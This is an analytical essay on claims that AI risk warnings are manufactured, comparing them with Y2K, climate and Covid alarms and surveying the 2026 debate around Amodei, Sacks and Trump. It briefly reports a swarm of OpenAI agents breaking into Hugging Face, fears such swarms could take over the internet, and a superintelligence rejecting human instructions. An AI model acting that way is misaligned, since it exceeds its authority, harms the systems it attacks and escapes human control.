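# Claims that technology dangers are manufactured: AI warnings compared with past alarms

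## What it means to call a danger manufactured

On 14 September 2026, US President Donald Trump declared on Truth Social that warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) were a hoax. Basu reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) that he put them in the same class as the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments. This is a manufactured-crisis claim, which holds that people who gain from an alarm have invented or inflated the danger. Critics made the same claim about the year 2000 computer problem, Covid-19 and climate change before they made it about AI, and they now cite those episodes to argue that experts raised false alarms for money or power then and are probably doing so again.

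The claim that a danger is manufactured combines three claims. Evidence for one is mostly not evidence for the others, so they have to be separated before any of them can be checked.

### Three claims in one

A critic who calls a danger manufactured may mean, first, that it is overstated. This charge, known as threat inflation, is that the people raising the alarm rate the danger higher than a fair reading of the evidence supports. Their financial interests are irrelevant to whether the charge is true. Settling it takes accident records, experiments and engineering analysis or, for something that has never happened, an argument about whether it could.

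Calling a danger manufactured also means claiming that certain people gain from the alarm. The evidence for this is contracts, budgets, share prices and votes. Gain is usually the easiest part of the claim to show, because protection costs money and somebody receives that money, as they would even if the danger were entirely real.

The last claim is an explanation, that these people raise the alarm *because* they gain from it. This causal claim implies that without the gain they would have kept quiet or said something milder. A list of who profited can't establish that. A critic would need something like private papers that contradict the public warnings, or a change in what these people said at about the time they began receiving money.

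A person can gain from warning about a danger, and warn because of that gain, even when the danger is real. Suppose a smoke-alarm manufacturer lobbies for a law that requires an alarm in every flat. He gains from the law and perhaps would never have lobbied otherwise, but fires still kill people in flats. Much of the persuasive force of a manufactured-crisis claim comes from documenting the gain thoroughly and letting the listener assume that it explains the warning and that the danger isn't real.

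The claim also blurs four different situations.

- A knowing hoax, where the person raising the alarm knows the danger is not there. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. The *BMJ* concluded in 2011 that the paper was a fraud. Lawyers preparing a case against the manufacturers had been paying Wakefield.
- Interested exaggeration, where there is some danger and a person with a stake stretches it. Thomas Edison, whose companies sold direct current, argued in 1889 for prohibiting the rival alternating current. High-voltage alternating current really did kill people, but a hazard that engineers could manage made a poor case for a ban.
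- Sincere error. The US Food and Drug Administration proposed a ban on saccharin in 1977, after rats on large doses of the sweetener developed bladder tumours. Later work traced the tumours to a mechanism peculiar to rats, and in 2000 the US government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens.
- A real danger that someone exploits for other ends. Shankaran, Lapesa and Wagner (2026), in *From Emotion to Expression*, give the example of US leaders who used fear of Islamist terrorism after 11 September 2001 to expand executive powers. Nobody needed to invent the attacks.

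"Hoax" properly applies only when someone knowingly manufactured the danger. This kind of manufacture is the hardest to prove because it requires evidence of what that person believed. The evidence people offer for a hoax is very often evidence that someone exploited the danger.

People tend to believe what it benefits them to believe, so someone can exaggerate a danger out of self-interest and still be sincere. A critic making the explanation claim can therefore be right that money explains the alarm but wrong that anyone is lying. Likewise, proof that the alarmed are sincere doesn't show that their interests haven't swayed them.

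### Securitisation: how an issue becomes an emergency

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, gives a detailed account of how people turn an issue into an emergency. The book is the leading text of the Copenhagen School in political science, and it calls this process securitisation. People securitise an issue when they present it as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics.

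Securitisation begins when an actor, usually one in a position of authority such as a head of government, a ministry or a party leader, names an object that must survive. This "referent object" might be a state, a national identity, an economy or a species. The actor says that something threatens the object's existence, and that no other problem will matter unless this one comes first. This attempt is called a "securitising move", and it succeeds when an audience accepts it. The actor can then take emergency measures that the audience would otherwise resist, such as rule by decree, secrecy, suspended rights or spending outside the usual budget. The definition that Stritzel (2007) quotes from Buzan and Wæver's later work has the same parts, including the call for "urgent and exceptional measures".

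Securitisation theory treats declaring a threat as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action as well as describing something. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, an introduction for students, repeats the theory's comparison with making a bet or naming a ship. A minister who says "this is a matter of national survival" is trying to change what the government may do next.

Many attempts to present something as a security threat fail because the audience doesn't accept the claim. In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) describes US efforts to present Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as such a threat. Max thinks the outcome is uncertain because European firms and governments have their own commercial ties and good experiences to weigh against the warning. Buzan et al. list conditions that make an attempt more likely to succeed: the speaker's standing, a story with a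 point of no return and a way out, and a threat that resembles things people already fear. Tanks on a border, for example, are easier to present as a threat than a slow change in soil chemistry.

AI warnings fit the scheme easily. The head of a company tells legislators that humanity may not survive and asks for limits on what companies may build. The case against slowing down can fit equally well. When a politician says that the nation's safety depends on keeping its lead over China, and that ordinary environmental or safety rules must therefore give way, the scheme's actor, object, audience and exceptional measure are all present.

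The fact that someone has securitised a danger does not show whether the danger is real. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde wanted to know who declares threats, on whose behalf, and with what results, and they deliberately left the reality of the threat out of the definition. E-International Relations' *The Absence of Methodology in Securitisation Theory* quotes a later statement of the same idea by Thierry Balzacq and Stefano Guzzini, that whether people treat an issue as a security problem need not depend on objective conditions. A government can therefore securitise a real threat, such as an invading army, as well as an imaginary one.

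Andrej Zwitter and de Wilde compare terrorism with traffic accidents. Terrorist attacks killed an average of 5,312 people a year worldwide between 1994 and 2004, while traffic accidents killed about 150,000 a year in 56 countries alone. Yet governments used emergency powers against terrorism and ordinary regulation for traffic. It is fair to conclude that they did not allocate attention according to the number of deaths. The comparison doesn't show that terrorism was imaginary, or even that the attention was wrong, since a count of past deaths leaves out what a future attack might do.

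Summaries of securitisation theory sometimes add a claim about motive that the 1998 definition doesn't contain. Shankaran and colleagues write that the approach highlights "intentional manipulation" and that political science views fear as something elites create and spread for strategic purposes. That is a reasonable description of some cases, but an official who honestly warned of a real flood would also count as a securitising actor if she asked for emergency powers and got them. The political theorist Rita Floyd has tried to bring back the question of whether the threat is real. In her account of when securitisation is justified, one condition is that an objective existential threat exists, and applying that condition requires studying the threat itself.

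### Moral panic, and the trouble with "disproportion"

A sociologist would more likely use the term "moral panic", meaning a surge of public concern, out of proportion to the harm, about a group or practice that people see as a threat to social values. Stanley Cohen made the term famous in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how Britain reacted to fights at seaside resorts between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) summarize the sequence he described in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*. A fairly minor incident draws sensational press coverage, public figures condemn the culprits as a threat to society's values, experts offer diagnoses, and the authorities bring in controls that often outlast the fear.

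Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned this into five criteria in *Moral Panics* (1994):

1. Concern: people worry more than they did about the behaviour of some group and its consequences, and the worry shows up in polls, press coverage or proposed laws.
2. Hostility: they come to see that group as an enemy of respectable society.
3. Consensus: a substantial part of the public, though not necessarily a majority, agrees that the threat is serious.
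4. Disproportion: the concern exceeds what the actual harm would justify.
5. Volatility: the panic erupts quickly and often subsides quickly.

A researcher can look for concern, hostility, consensus and volatility by reading newspapers and running surveys. All four can be present when the danger is real. A new and lethal epidemic would produce a sudden surge of widely shared worry, probably some hostility towards whoever people blamed, and a quick fall in interest once it passed. Only disproportion separates a moral panic from a justified alarm, and nobody can judge a reaction disproportionate without already knowing the size of the harm. Calling a reaction a moral panic therefore includes the claim that the danger was overstated, which has to be established first.

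Stuart Hall and colleagues argued in *Policing the Crisis* (1978) that the British alarm over mugging was a moral panic that served the state. P. A. J. Waddington replied in 1986 that they had no criterion for how much alarm the mugging figures would have warranted, and that without one the term "moral panic" was polemical. Goode and Ben-Yehuda offered practical signs of disproportion, such as invented or inflated figures, far less attention to other harms of equal size, and a jump in concern when nothing about the harm has changed. These signs work tolerably well for street crime, because there are records of it. But a technology that does not exist yet has no victim count to inflate, and concern about it may jump just because people learned something.

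Luccioni and LaCroix's paper contains both an easy case and a hard one. It cites research on AI companions, the chatbots that people use for company, in which early fears of isolation often turned out to be exaggerated. Researchers could test those fears by studying the users. The paper then applies the same vocabulary to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or unrecoverable collapse, where no equivalent study is possible. There are arguments that this risk is tiny, but anyone who thinks so has to rely on those arguments.

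Luccioni and LaCroix also concede that AI departs from Cohen's pattern. They hold the executives, scientists and investors of the companies building AI chiefly responsible for the catastrophic warnings, and the warnings target a product, whereas Cohen's folk devils were people at the margins of society. They call this an inversion and attribute it to the companies' interests, because a company that says its product could end civilisation is also telling investors how powerful the product is. This may be right, but it is a hypothesis about why executives talk as they do, and it needs support beyond the talk's resemblance to a panic. Goode and Ben-Yehuda thought that popular anxiety together with the work of interest groups explained most panics better than engineering by elites did.

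### Baptists and bootleggers

Neither theory does much to explain the ordinary case in which sincere people and people who stand to gain want the same thing. Bruce Yandle, then an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, supplied the standard model in a 1983 article for the magazine *Regulation*. His example was the Sunday closing laws of the American South. Baptists wanted a ban on Sunday liquor sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted it because it closed their legal competitors for one day a week.

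The two groups need not meet or like each other. The Baptists supply a public reason that a politician can repeat in a speech. The bootleggers have a concentrated financial interest in keeping the law, and can back the politician quietly. Yandle argued that a rule with both kinds of supporter is more likely to succeed than a rule with only one, and that the bootleggers will care a great deal about its details. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms they are meant to restrain.

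In the bootleggers-and-Baptists model, bootleggers profit when liquor shops close, whether or not the Baptists are right that alcohol is harmful. The model therefore can't show whether alcohol is harmful, and finding a bootlegger in the coalition is poor evidence against the Baptists' claim.

When an industry gains from a safety rule, that is a much better reason to read the rule closely than to doubt the danger. *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), by Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, describes how environmental groups and producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States could both support the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act. The environmental groups wanted less sulphur dioxide from power stations, and the coal producers wanted to keep their customers. In practice, the amendments pushed new coal plants to install scrubbers (equipment that strips sulphur from the smoke) even where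 switching to low-sulphur western coal would have been cheaper. The coal producers' interests distorted the remedy, but the pollution was harmful all along. The same could happen with AI. Luccioni and LaCroix note that licensing and costly compliance procedures may favour large established laboratories over small competitors, depending on how legislators design them. A person could fully accept that worry and still think the danger from AI is serious.

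### What a motive can and cannot show

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is a mistake that logicians call the genetic fallacy. For example, a person's motive for warning that a dam will burst does not determine whether it will.

Motives still matter, though. If an engineer says the dam will burst but shows nobody her measurements, her word is the only evidence, and a contract to rebuild the dam makes her word weaker evidence. How much weaker depends on how likely she would be to give the same warning if the dam were sound. Once she publishes the measurements and an engineer with no contract gets the same readings, her motive hardly matters. So when people stand to gain from a warning they give, that is a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on their word. If there is none, the warning is unproven but not necessarily false.

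The same rule applies to people who deny a danger. Companies facing restrictions have an interest in reassuring people, and organised efforts to make a well-supported danger look uncertain are called manufactured doubt. Trump is not a disinterested judge of AI either. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that his 2026 financial disclosures show millions of dollars in purchases of shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Oracle and other companies with AI projects. A stake in the outcome cannot be enough to refute a claim, because people on both sides have one, and the warnings and the denials cannot both be false.

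Whether the danger was real and whether anyone promoting the alarm or the remedy stood to gain are separate questions. Evidence about money and power can answer only the second, which determines an episode's column in the table below. A claim that a crisis was manufactured places the episode in the bottom left cell, so it also requires evidence that the danger was not real.

| | Someone promoting the alarm or remedy stood to gain | No one promoting it had an evident gain in view |
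|---|---|---|
| **The danger was real** | Sulphur dioxide from US power stations: producers of high-sulphur coal had a stake in the 1977 scrubber rule. | The space shuttle Challenger, 1986: engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that cold could disable the booster seals, to the discomfort of their own employer. |
| **The danger was not real** | Halley's comet, 1910: hawkers sold "comet pills" to people who feared that gas in the comet's tail would poison the air. | Ignition of the atmosphere, 1942: the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could set the air alight, and his colleagues' calculations indicated that it could not. |

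## Who says AI warnings are inflated, and what they say

People were accusing AI companies of exaggerating the danger of their own products well before ChatGPT existed. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that continued whatever text a user typed, but declined to release the full version, saying it feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others and send spam. It published a version about a twelfth of the size, then larger ones in May and August, and the complete model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Newspapers had meanwhile described GPT-2 as an AI too dangerous to release. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine-learning research at Nvidia, complained that OpenAI was spreading hype and fear while keeping other researchers from reproducing its results.

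GPT-2 is a mild example of a false alarm, because OpenAI had warned about spammers rather than extinction and had called the staged release an experiment. But the critics had a point, because the company got worldwide publicity for a product by calling it risky. Dario Amodei, one of the researchers behind GPT-2, later left to co-found Anthropic, a rival that presents itself as the more cautious company. Many of the later accusations are about him.

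Two open letters brought the risk of extinction to a much wider public in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed this letter. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did many academics.

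The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen replied in June with an essay called "Why AI Will Save the World". He called the fear a moral panic and used Yandle's model to explain it. In his version, the Baptists sincerely believed in the danger, although he noted that some of them drew salaries for worrying about it. The bootleggers were company heads who would profit if government licences protected them from start-ups and open-source rivals, whose models anyone can download and modify. Andreessen argued separately that the danger was unreal because software isn't alive, has no goals and therefore cannot want to kill anyone, and his conclusion depends on this argument. His firm invests in AI start-ups, which strict licensing would hurt.

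Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. He already doubted the danger in 2015, long before any such lobbying, when he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

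Other critics blamed activists and the press that gave them a platform. Techdirt's *2024*, a review of that year's backlash, lists people who predicted the end of humanity and soon afterwards spoke to official audiences. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute addressed a forum in the US Congress, and Connor Leahy, who runs the start-up Conjecture, appeared on CNN and at the House of Lords.

### The charge reaches the White House

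David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's adviser on AI, began with a fairly moderate version of the claim. On the *All-In* podcast in May 2025, he called loss of control and widespread unemployment "legitimate things to worry about", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). But he complained that Anthropic hyped these concerns to a level that no evidence supported, and he suspected an agenda. In October 2025, after the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his own fear of AI, Sacks accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

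By August 2026 Sacks was attacking a proposed standards body for AI, modelled on the one that oversees US stockbrokers. He said Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were behind it. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for licences, and predicted that the delays would let China take the lead.

In Europe, critics said the same fear *weakened* regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026) made this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written in April for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision-making. He starts with the cigarette executives who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives do something new by talking about a future catastrophe, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes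 look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have made.

Most of Kayser-Bril's evidence is about timing. US government papers from 2016 and European Commission papers from 2021 listed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the May letter and praised the voluntary rules that companies had drawn up in the United States. Kayser-Bril writes that she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act a few months later. He also points out that none of the executives who signed the March letter stopped work. But ChatGPT came out between the 2021 papers and the 2023 speech, and it would probably have changed official lists of risks even if the executives had no strategy. He also attributes the May letter to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed it but did not publish it.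 Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives secretly agreed on a plan, and thinks it more likely that they saw how well the story worked.

### September 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. His reason, quoted by the science writer Philip Ball in an essay in Prospect, was that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Coxon added that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, supported him. Hubinger estimates the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to OpEdNews' *Big AI*. On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the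 BBC's *Newsnight* that this figure was "not unreasonable".

Accusations of a publicity stunt came before any company head had joined in. Stauffer (2026), in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, raised the possibility on 10 September, pointing to a simultaneous push for new regulations. A few days later Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, stressed that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. Bode also argued that the press's obsession with doomsday misdirects attention from a deadlier problem, which is that US regulators no longer function. Coxon's short stay is a fair reason to doubt how much he knew about Anthropic, but it has no bearing on what Hubinger or Hinton said.

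On Saturday 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted to slow AI development because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes his worry that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. Amodei wanted outside evaluators in the laboratories and international cooperation on AI development. Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that they agreed. According to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), Altman also said that he would delay OpenAI's stock-market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns.

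Sacks told them on Sunday to "go ahead". He conceded that he could not see what they saw in their laboratories, and said he would support a company that slowed down because its unreleased models were frightening. But he told them to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission or that their motives were purely altruistic, since they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. This is quite different from his charge of regulatory capture the year before, which a company could pursue by exaggerating a danger it didn't believe in, because a company has reason to fear liability only if it thinks such an attack could happen.

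Trump had already told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were bringing up dangers that would never happen. In his "hoax" posts of Monday 14 September, he added that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and suggested that the people who wanted guardrails were the same people who had warned about climate change. That would count against Amodei or Altman only if they had themselves made climate warnings that proved wrong. Trump was still citing past warnings against the people he was criticising a week later, when Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) quoted him on "the same people that said, 'We'll all be dead'".

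In one of Monday's posts, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant to mock their business sense, but if the rules really would bankrupt the companies, self-interest can't explain why they asked for them. Vice President JD Vance drew the opposite conclusion that morning. He found it odd that frontier companies were "begging the government to regulate them" and said, as Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* reports, that it felt a bit like a Trojan horse.

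Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has called the risks of AI overblown. Trump phoned him that Monday during a live interview at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, and the two agreed on speakerphone that there was too much alarmism. Nvidia sells the chips that AI laboratories train their models on, so a slowdown would reduce its sales. Basu reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had already suggested that the previous week's warnings were a coordinated "psyop" linked to the coming elections and to competition from open-source AI.

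Four subscribers to AI services took this suspicion to court on 18 September. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' agreement to "pace the frontier" was illegal collusion that deprived customers of better products.

### October to December 2026

In October, *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, published in *The American Conservative*, argued that pacing would create a cartel and that the evaluators Amodei favoured had personal and financial ties to Anthropic, though it allowed that he may have some benevolent intentions. On 15 October, Alexander (2026) replied to accusations of this kind in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He rejected three alleged motives for the warnings (advertising the product, distracting people from present harms, and regulatory capture), partly because researchers with no company ties are just as worried.

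Trump kept promoting the technology. In late October he said the government would ban the term "artificial intelligence" from its documents and use "Super Intelligence" instead. In November, days after Democrats won the midterm elections with several candidates promising closer regulation of AI, he posted that he was "100% in favor" of AI, according to The Daily Beast's *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders*. His AI task force met that month to discuss how to persuade banks, energy firms and emergency services to report attacks carried out with AI. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* presents this as a contradiction, but it is only a partial one, because a government can take cyberattacks by AI agents seriously and still think that AI will never take over the world.

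Critics also compared AI warnings to the year 2000 computer problem (Y2K). Smith (2026) made the comparison in the headline of *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*, published on 8 November. Two days later, Townhall's *Panic-Induced AI Regulations Are Backfiring* (2026) found "shades of Y2K" in Amodei's forecasts. In 2024 he said superintelligent systems could plausibly arrive as early as 2025, and he has since moved the date back. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of computer code within months, but later that year the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the share closer to 50 per cent. These are fair criticisms of his timing, but a figure from 2025 doesn't show how much code AI writes a year or more later, and a forecaster who is early may still be right about the direction.

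Not all the sceptics dismissed the danger. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two long-standing critics of environmental apocalypticism doubted that anyone could meaningfully estimate "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe. They saw little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had acted of their own volition. But they wrote that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous or self-aware, and they wanted developers and governments to address that risk. The same point answers Andreessen's argument that software can't want to kill anyone.

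Other insiders also gave warnings. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of it. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari asked how many more engineers and scientists from leading AI companies would have to speak up before Congress acted. The cartel critics distrust such warnings because they come from inside the industry, but Ansari treated that as a reason to believe them.

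Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, with five principles for legislation. Companies would assess risks before training a new frontier model, submit to government or licensed testing, and host permanent evaluators. They would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. An agency could block a model that lacked the safeguards its capabilities required. He said Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

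David Strom, a columnist for the conservative site Hot Air, replied the next day in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). He argues that the outside auditors would all be Anthropic's friends, and that the plan would fence off the American market while Chinese laboratories carried on. He also makes a claim that could be checked, that Anthropic circulated a draft bill defining a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ computing operations, about a hundredth of what today's leading models use. If so, the bill would cover many smaller developers, despite Amodei's assurance that the rules he supports apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. That would be a good reason to change the threshold, whatever one thinks of the danger.

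Sacks seems to share at least one of the fears he has accused Anthropic of exploiting. Freedom Bunker quotes him as saying that his biggest worry is a company training a superintelligence to see itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions, which he called "a recipe for Frankenstein".

### Whom the critics accuse

Ball and Kayser-Bril accuse AI companies of gaining power through fear. Ball says the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, so that journalists defer to anyone who works there. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender's complaint that the press is credulous towards both boosters and doomers and puts outside critics in a "sceptics box". Ball accepts that AI has real risks, including lost jobs, stolen work, disinformation and possibly help with bioweapons. But he rejects the idea of a machine that outgrows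 humanity, partly because he considers the industry's "general intelligence" an arbitrary collection of saleable skills. He does not accuse the companies of a knowing hoax, because he thinks they now believe their own myth. Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) adds that the rhetoric may be holding up the stock market. Share prices slipped, however, on the Monday after Amodei's essay, as traders considered a slower build-out.

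The second group says that AI companies want a cartel. PJ Media's *Welcome to the Age of Psyops* (2026) lists how the companies would benefit from talk of doom. It would advertise their technology and let them shut out competitors, and official rules would give them a defence when someone misused a model. Strom (2026), in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID*, had already gone further in September. He wrote that circumstantial evidence pointed to a panic planned in advance and incidents that were "staged", but admitted in the same sentence that there was "no direct proof". Hours later Strom (2026), in *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, named cyberattacks and control of information as real dangers of AI. He is therefore alleging exaggeration as well as conspiracy, and evidence of staging would be relevant only to the conspiracy charge.

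*The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*, published earlier in 2026 by the conservative newsletter The Dossier, accuses Senator Bernie Sanders and others of using fear to win control over the economy. It mainly disputes a Senate committee report's warning that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million US jobs in a decade. It cites the Yale Budget Lab, which found no economy-wide disruption of employment, and Anthropic research that found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. These findings are evidence against a claim that mass unemployment has already begun, but they are much weaker evidence about the rest of the decade and no evidence about extinction. The newsletter's September article, *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, instead accuses AI companies and their allies of wanting a cartel and a "U.N. for AI".

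Michael Lind (2026) argues in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* that existing laws, with some changes, are adequate. He cites Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, as unlikely allies on this. Lind thinks that industry self-regulation and a comprehensive AI law both mistakenly treat AI as one technology, when it is a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and defence. His objection does not require anyone to be dishonest, and he could be right about this even if the danger is serious. However, the laws Trump and Khan have in mind mostly punish companies after they have done something harmful, so they are poorly suited to a harm that nobody could recover from.

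These accusations don't form a single argument. Kayser-Bril thinks that talk of extinction helped companies escape regulation, and Sacks thinks that it brings about regulation they want. Both could be partly true, since a company might want fewer rules about discrimination and more licensing of its rivals, but the critics would fix the problem in opposite ways. Ball wants governments to regulate the industry more closely, while The Dossier says they should leave it alone. Trump's view that regulation would ruin the companies contradicts the view that it would make them a cartel. His claim that only China was happy about the campaign against AI is also disputed. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman answered Amodei's call to slow down by condemning "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

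### Which past alarms they invoke

Critics also choose different precedents, and they choose them for different reasons.

| Critic | Accused | Earlier episode | Claimed likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strom | Elites, above all Anthropic | Y2K, climate change, Covid-19 | Demands for power: panic leads to controls that benefit elites |
| The Dossier | Politicians, later AI companies too | Climate change | Missed dates, followed by louder demands for power |
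| Trump | AI company heads and other advocates of guardrails | Climate change | The same people supposedly gave both warnings |
| Townhall | Amodei | Y2K | Missed dates |
| Lind | Advocates of sweeping new rules | Covid-19 | Haste in making rules |
| Prospect (Ball) | AI companies and a deferential press | Stories of rebellious machines since *Frankenstein* | Insider experts and media amplification |
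| Kayser-Bril | AI companies | Tobacco; Musk's "hyperloop" train | Diverting attention to avoid regulation |

The most fully argued comparison is with climate change. In The Spectator Australia's *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria* (2026), a columnist reviews a documentary about Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive who now warns about AI. The columnist recalls Al Gore's prediction that Arctic summer ice would be gone by 2014 and concludes that such forecasters are unreliable. He also points to insider experts and to demands for power, arguing that the proposed remedies mean more committees, institutes and board seats for the educated people who applaud the warnings.

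The Dossier adds that alarmists have made their prophecy impossible to disprove, because they treat layoffs as proof of the danger and an absence of layoffs as proof that people acted in time. This is a reasonable complaint about anyone who refuses to say what would change their mind. But warnings do sometimes prompt people to prevent the harm, and those warnings will look false afterwards. Distinguishing them from false alarms takes evidence about what people did in response.

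Comparisons with Covid-19 and Y2K were made months before September. In February, Briggs wrote in *AI Is Driving Many Crazy* that the AI panic looked as if Covid had infected Y2K. He offered the reassurance that anyone can unplug a computer, and compared people who reject it with those who had rejected his reassurances about climate change and the pandemic. This comparison is about how people respond to reassurance, and they might also reject a reassurance because it is wrong. Others cite much older alarms. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* cites forecasts of famine, and Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, cites predictions of civilisation-ending war.

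Critics of AI warnings use tobacco as both a contrast and a parallel. Kayser-Bril contrasts AI companies, which proclaim the danger of their product, with cigarette companies, which denied it. The American Conservative's *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!* compares AI companies that ask for regulation to Philip Morris. That company lobbied for a US law restricting cigarette advertising, supposedly to protect its half of the market from newcomers, although the hazard of smoking was real.

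Commentators disagree even more about climate change as a precedent. The Dossier treats it as a false alarm that campaigners are now repeating with AI. Wonkette's *AI Is Going To Kill Us All* (2026), from the left, treats it as the real emergency and argues that invented fears about AI distract people from it while raising share prices. The environmentalist Bill McKibben, who signed the May 2023 statement, said that because people failed to heed early warnings about the climate, it would be smart to think AI through.

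## Whether interests explain the AI warnings

Critics attribute the AI warnings to four motives: advertising a product, getting rules that keep competitors out, attracting money and influence for studying the danger, and distracting everyone from the harm AI already does. Each motive implies something about who would give warnings and what they would ask for, and the record is complete enough to check some of these implications.

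### Advertising the product

If warnings about AI's dangers help sell it, we would expect them to come mainly from people who sell AI. We would also expect investors to welcome the warnings, and companies to keep quiet about any danger that would put buyers off.

The publicity OpenAI got from withholding GPT-2 fits this explanation, and so does the rise in the company's value. A share sale in early 2023 valued OpenAI at about $29 billion. Its chief executive later signed a statement about the risk of human extinction from AI, and by October 2025 employees were selling shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion.

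The release of ChatGPT explains the rise at least as well, though. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, make this point about the whole industry, where funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. ChatGPT excited investors and frightened other people, so funding and alarm would have risen together even if neither caused the other.

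Companies have also tried to keep some warnings quiet. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to risks. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI that year, refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he believed he would lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. This evidence counts only against the crudest version of the claim that AI warnings are advertising, because a company could gain from vague talk of all-powerful future machines and still lose from an employee's account of a rushed safety test.

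On Monday 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Nvidia fell 3.2 per cent in early trading and an index of chipmakers fell about 6 per cent, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026). The S&P 500 closed down only 0.5 per cent, but a fund that tracks chipmakers closed down 5.3 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *S&P 500, Nasdaq, Dow Drop On Chipmaker Weakness, Treasury Yield Pressure*.

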